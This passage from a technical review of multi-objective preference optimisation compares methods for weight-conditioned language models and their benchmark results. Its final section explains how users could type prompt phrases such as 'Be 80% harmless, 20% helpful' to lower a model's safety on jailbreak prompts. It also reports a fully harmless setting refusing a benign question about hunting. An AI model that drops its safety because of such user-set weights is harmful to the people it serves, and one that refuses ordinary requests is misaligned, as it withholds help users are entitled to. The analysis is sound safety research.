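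Ren and colleagues also show how to change β after training. For given labels, the best margin does not depend on β, so doubling β halves how far the log-probabilities should move from the reference model. Averaging the trained model's scores with the reference model's has the same effect as doubling β. They demonstrated this on models that rank web search results. In a language model, the scores would need to be normalised over every possible response, so mixing the two models token by token would only approximate this effect.

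*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* also promises control after training, but in the loss it gives, the policy does not receive the weights as input. For each prompt, the method draws random weights, uses them to average the preference distributions for several qualities, and trains the policy to match the result. This loss is linear in the weights, so its average over uniformly drawn weights equals the loss at equal weights. Training therefore produces a single policy with a fixed balance between the qualities.

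The paper's experiments compare different weights during training, not during use. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters averaged 45.5% to 45.8% on six benchmarks when trained on one quality, 46.2% with equal weights, and 46.8% when training favoured weights that were predicted to score well. Ordinary DPO reached 43.7%. These figures are not evidence that a user can adjust the model, though ranking several responses on several qualities may well be useful.

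### Getting the policy to follow the setting

Several papers from 2026 propose ways to make conditioned models follow their settings more closely. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, train Llama models with PPO and add a penalty when the average rewards are too far from the weights. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, for instance, the average rewards should be near 0.3 and 0.7. At each step, a calculation like MGDA's balances this penalty against the weighted reward.

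They measured control with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the results are in the same order as the requested weights. Their method scored 1.00 on both pairs of objectives. Rewards-in-Context scored 0.78 and 0.91, but rewarded soups scored 1.00 and 0.96, so correct ordering is not a demanding test. A model could also score 1.00 while barely changing its behaviour. Hypervolume separated the methods more clearly on humour and helpfulness, where the new method scored 14.18 and Rewards-in-Context 6.69. On harmlessness and helpfulness, they scored 10.22 and 9.26.

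The penalty has the same drawback as CPO's requested levels. At weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it would penalise a policy that averaged 0.9 on both objectives unless the tolerance was wide, even though the policy did better on both.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, found that MO-ODPO's rewards varied widely at a single setting and overlapped heavily between settings. A user who changed the weights might therefore see little difference. Their remedy is to draw a second set of weights, w⁻, for each response written under weights w⁺, and add the loss

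−log σ( k log(π(y | x, w⁺) / π_ref(y | x, w⁺)) − k log(π(y | x, w⁻) / π_ref(y | x, w⁻)) )

where k sets the strength. Only the second term affects the update, so training makes the response less likely under the weights that did not produce it. This should make the settings easier to tell apart. It could also do harm where the setting ought to make no difference, such as on a simple factual question, because the extra loss involves no judgement of quality.

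On Alpaca-7B, hypervolume rose from 1.54 with MO-ODPO to 2.70 with the new method, and a measure of how much rewards varied within a setting fell from 0.62 to 0.29. The gains on Qwen3-8B were smaller, with hypervolume rising from 1.68 to 1.98 and the variation falling from 0.57 to 0.52. With humour added as a third objective, the new method raised hypervolume from 3.12 to 5.84.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MO-ODPO. Xie and colleagues say that their method without the extra loss is equivalent to MO-ODPO, but their formula adds up one DPO loss per objective, whereas Gupta and colleagues combine the scores into a single label. When objectives conflict on a pair, the sum of losses is lowest at a finite margin, while training on a single label pushes the margin up without limit. If the baseline used the sum of losses, that could explain some of the overlap between settings.

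In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) study how to choose training weights. They trained LLaMA-2-7B with PPO and found that mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but left almost no range of trade-offs between humour and helpfulness. Using mostly extreme weights restored that range. Their method therefore shifts the distribution of weights during training toward those on which the current policy performs worst. It uses each response's approximate rank within its batch instead of the raw reward, so that an objective with larger reward values does not dominate the choice of weights.

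This method had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives in the study's main comparison. Training took 8.95 GPU-hours, slightly less than the roughly 9.3 needed for a single policy with fixed weights. Rewarded soups took 18.53 GPU-hours, and a set of 11 fixed-weight policies took 101.94. When Lee and colleagues scored the responses again with reward models not used in training, their method stayed ahead, while the performance of Rewards-in-Context fell sharply. The five baselines did not include MO-ODPO, so these results do not show whether PPO or DPO is the better basis for conditioning.

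### Unfamiliar settings and long prompts

A model cannot train on every possible setting. He and colleagues trained on 11 sets of weights and then tested four random groups of new ones. Performance did not obviously decline, but training had included both extremes, so every new setting lay between those used in training.

In a harder test, Lee and colleagues trained a policy on one pair of objectives and then named a different pair in the prompt. The policy covered four to five times the range that the untrained base model did with the same prompts. This suggests it had learned something general about following stated weights. However, both pairs included helpfulness, so only one objective was new.

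The rest of the prompt can also weaken the setting's effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that the weights compete with the other text for influence over the response, and their method's lead over others was largest on the data set with longer prompts. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights can guide the outcome but not guarantee it. Even perfect adherence to the weights would not guarantee a particular level of safety, because a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness sets only how much harmlessness counts.

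### Who chooses the weights

An adjustable model can be set to behave badly. In Guo and colleagues' single-objective CPO runs, the harmlessness score on jailbreak prompts was 7.64 at the high setting and 1.56 at the low one. The low setting was less safe than supervised fine-tuning alone, which scored 2.60. Guo and colleagues warn that malicious users could exploit this, and say developers should consider carefully whether to give full access.

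A developer could fix the harmlessness setting and let users adjust only the others. This is harder to enforce when the setting is ordinary text. Lee and colleagues' prompts begin with phrases like "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", which any user could type. A model trained to follow such a phrase at the start of a prompt might also follow it later in the prompt. Ren and colleagues' weights enter through a separate channel, so a user who can only type text cannot change them directly.

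A developer could also leave low harmlessness weights out of training. The model would then not be trained to be harmful on request, but it would have to extrapolate if given a low weight, and He and colleagues' test does not cover extrapolation.

The highest harmlessness setting isn't a safe default. With all the weight on harmlessness, Lee and colleagues' model refused to say which animals people can hunt for fun. With equal weights, it listed deer, turkey and other game, and advised checking local laws and getting a licence. Equal weights gave the more sensible answer here, but a request for help with a crime might need a different balance.

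Users may also find it hard to express what they want as numbers. A weight's effect depends on the scale of the rewards, which Gupta and colleagues adjusted to run from roughly 0 to 1. If the helpfulness scores had covered twice that range, equal weights would have given helpfulness twice the influence. He and colleagues suggest that a small translation module could turn plain-language requests into weights. The module's designer would then decide how much harmlessness to give up when a user asks for a franker answer.
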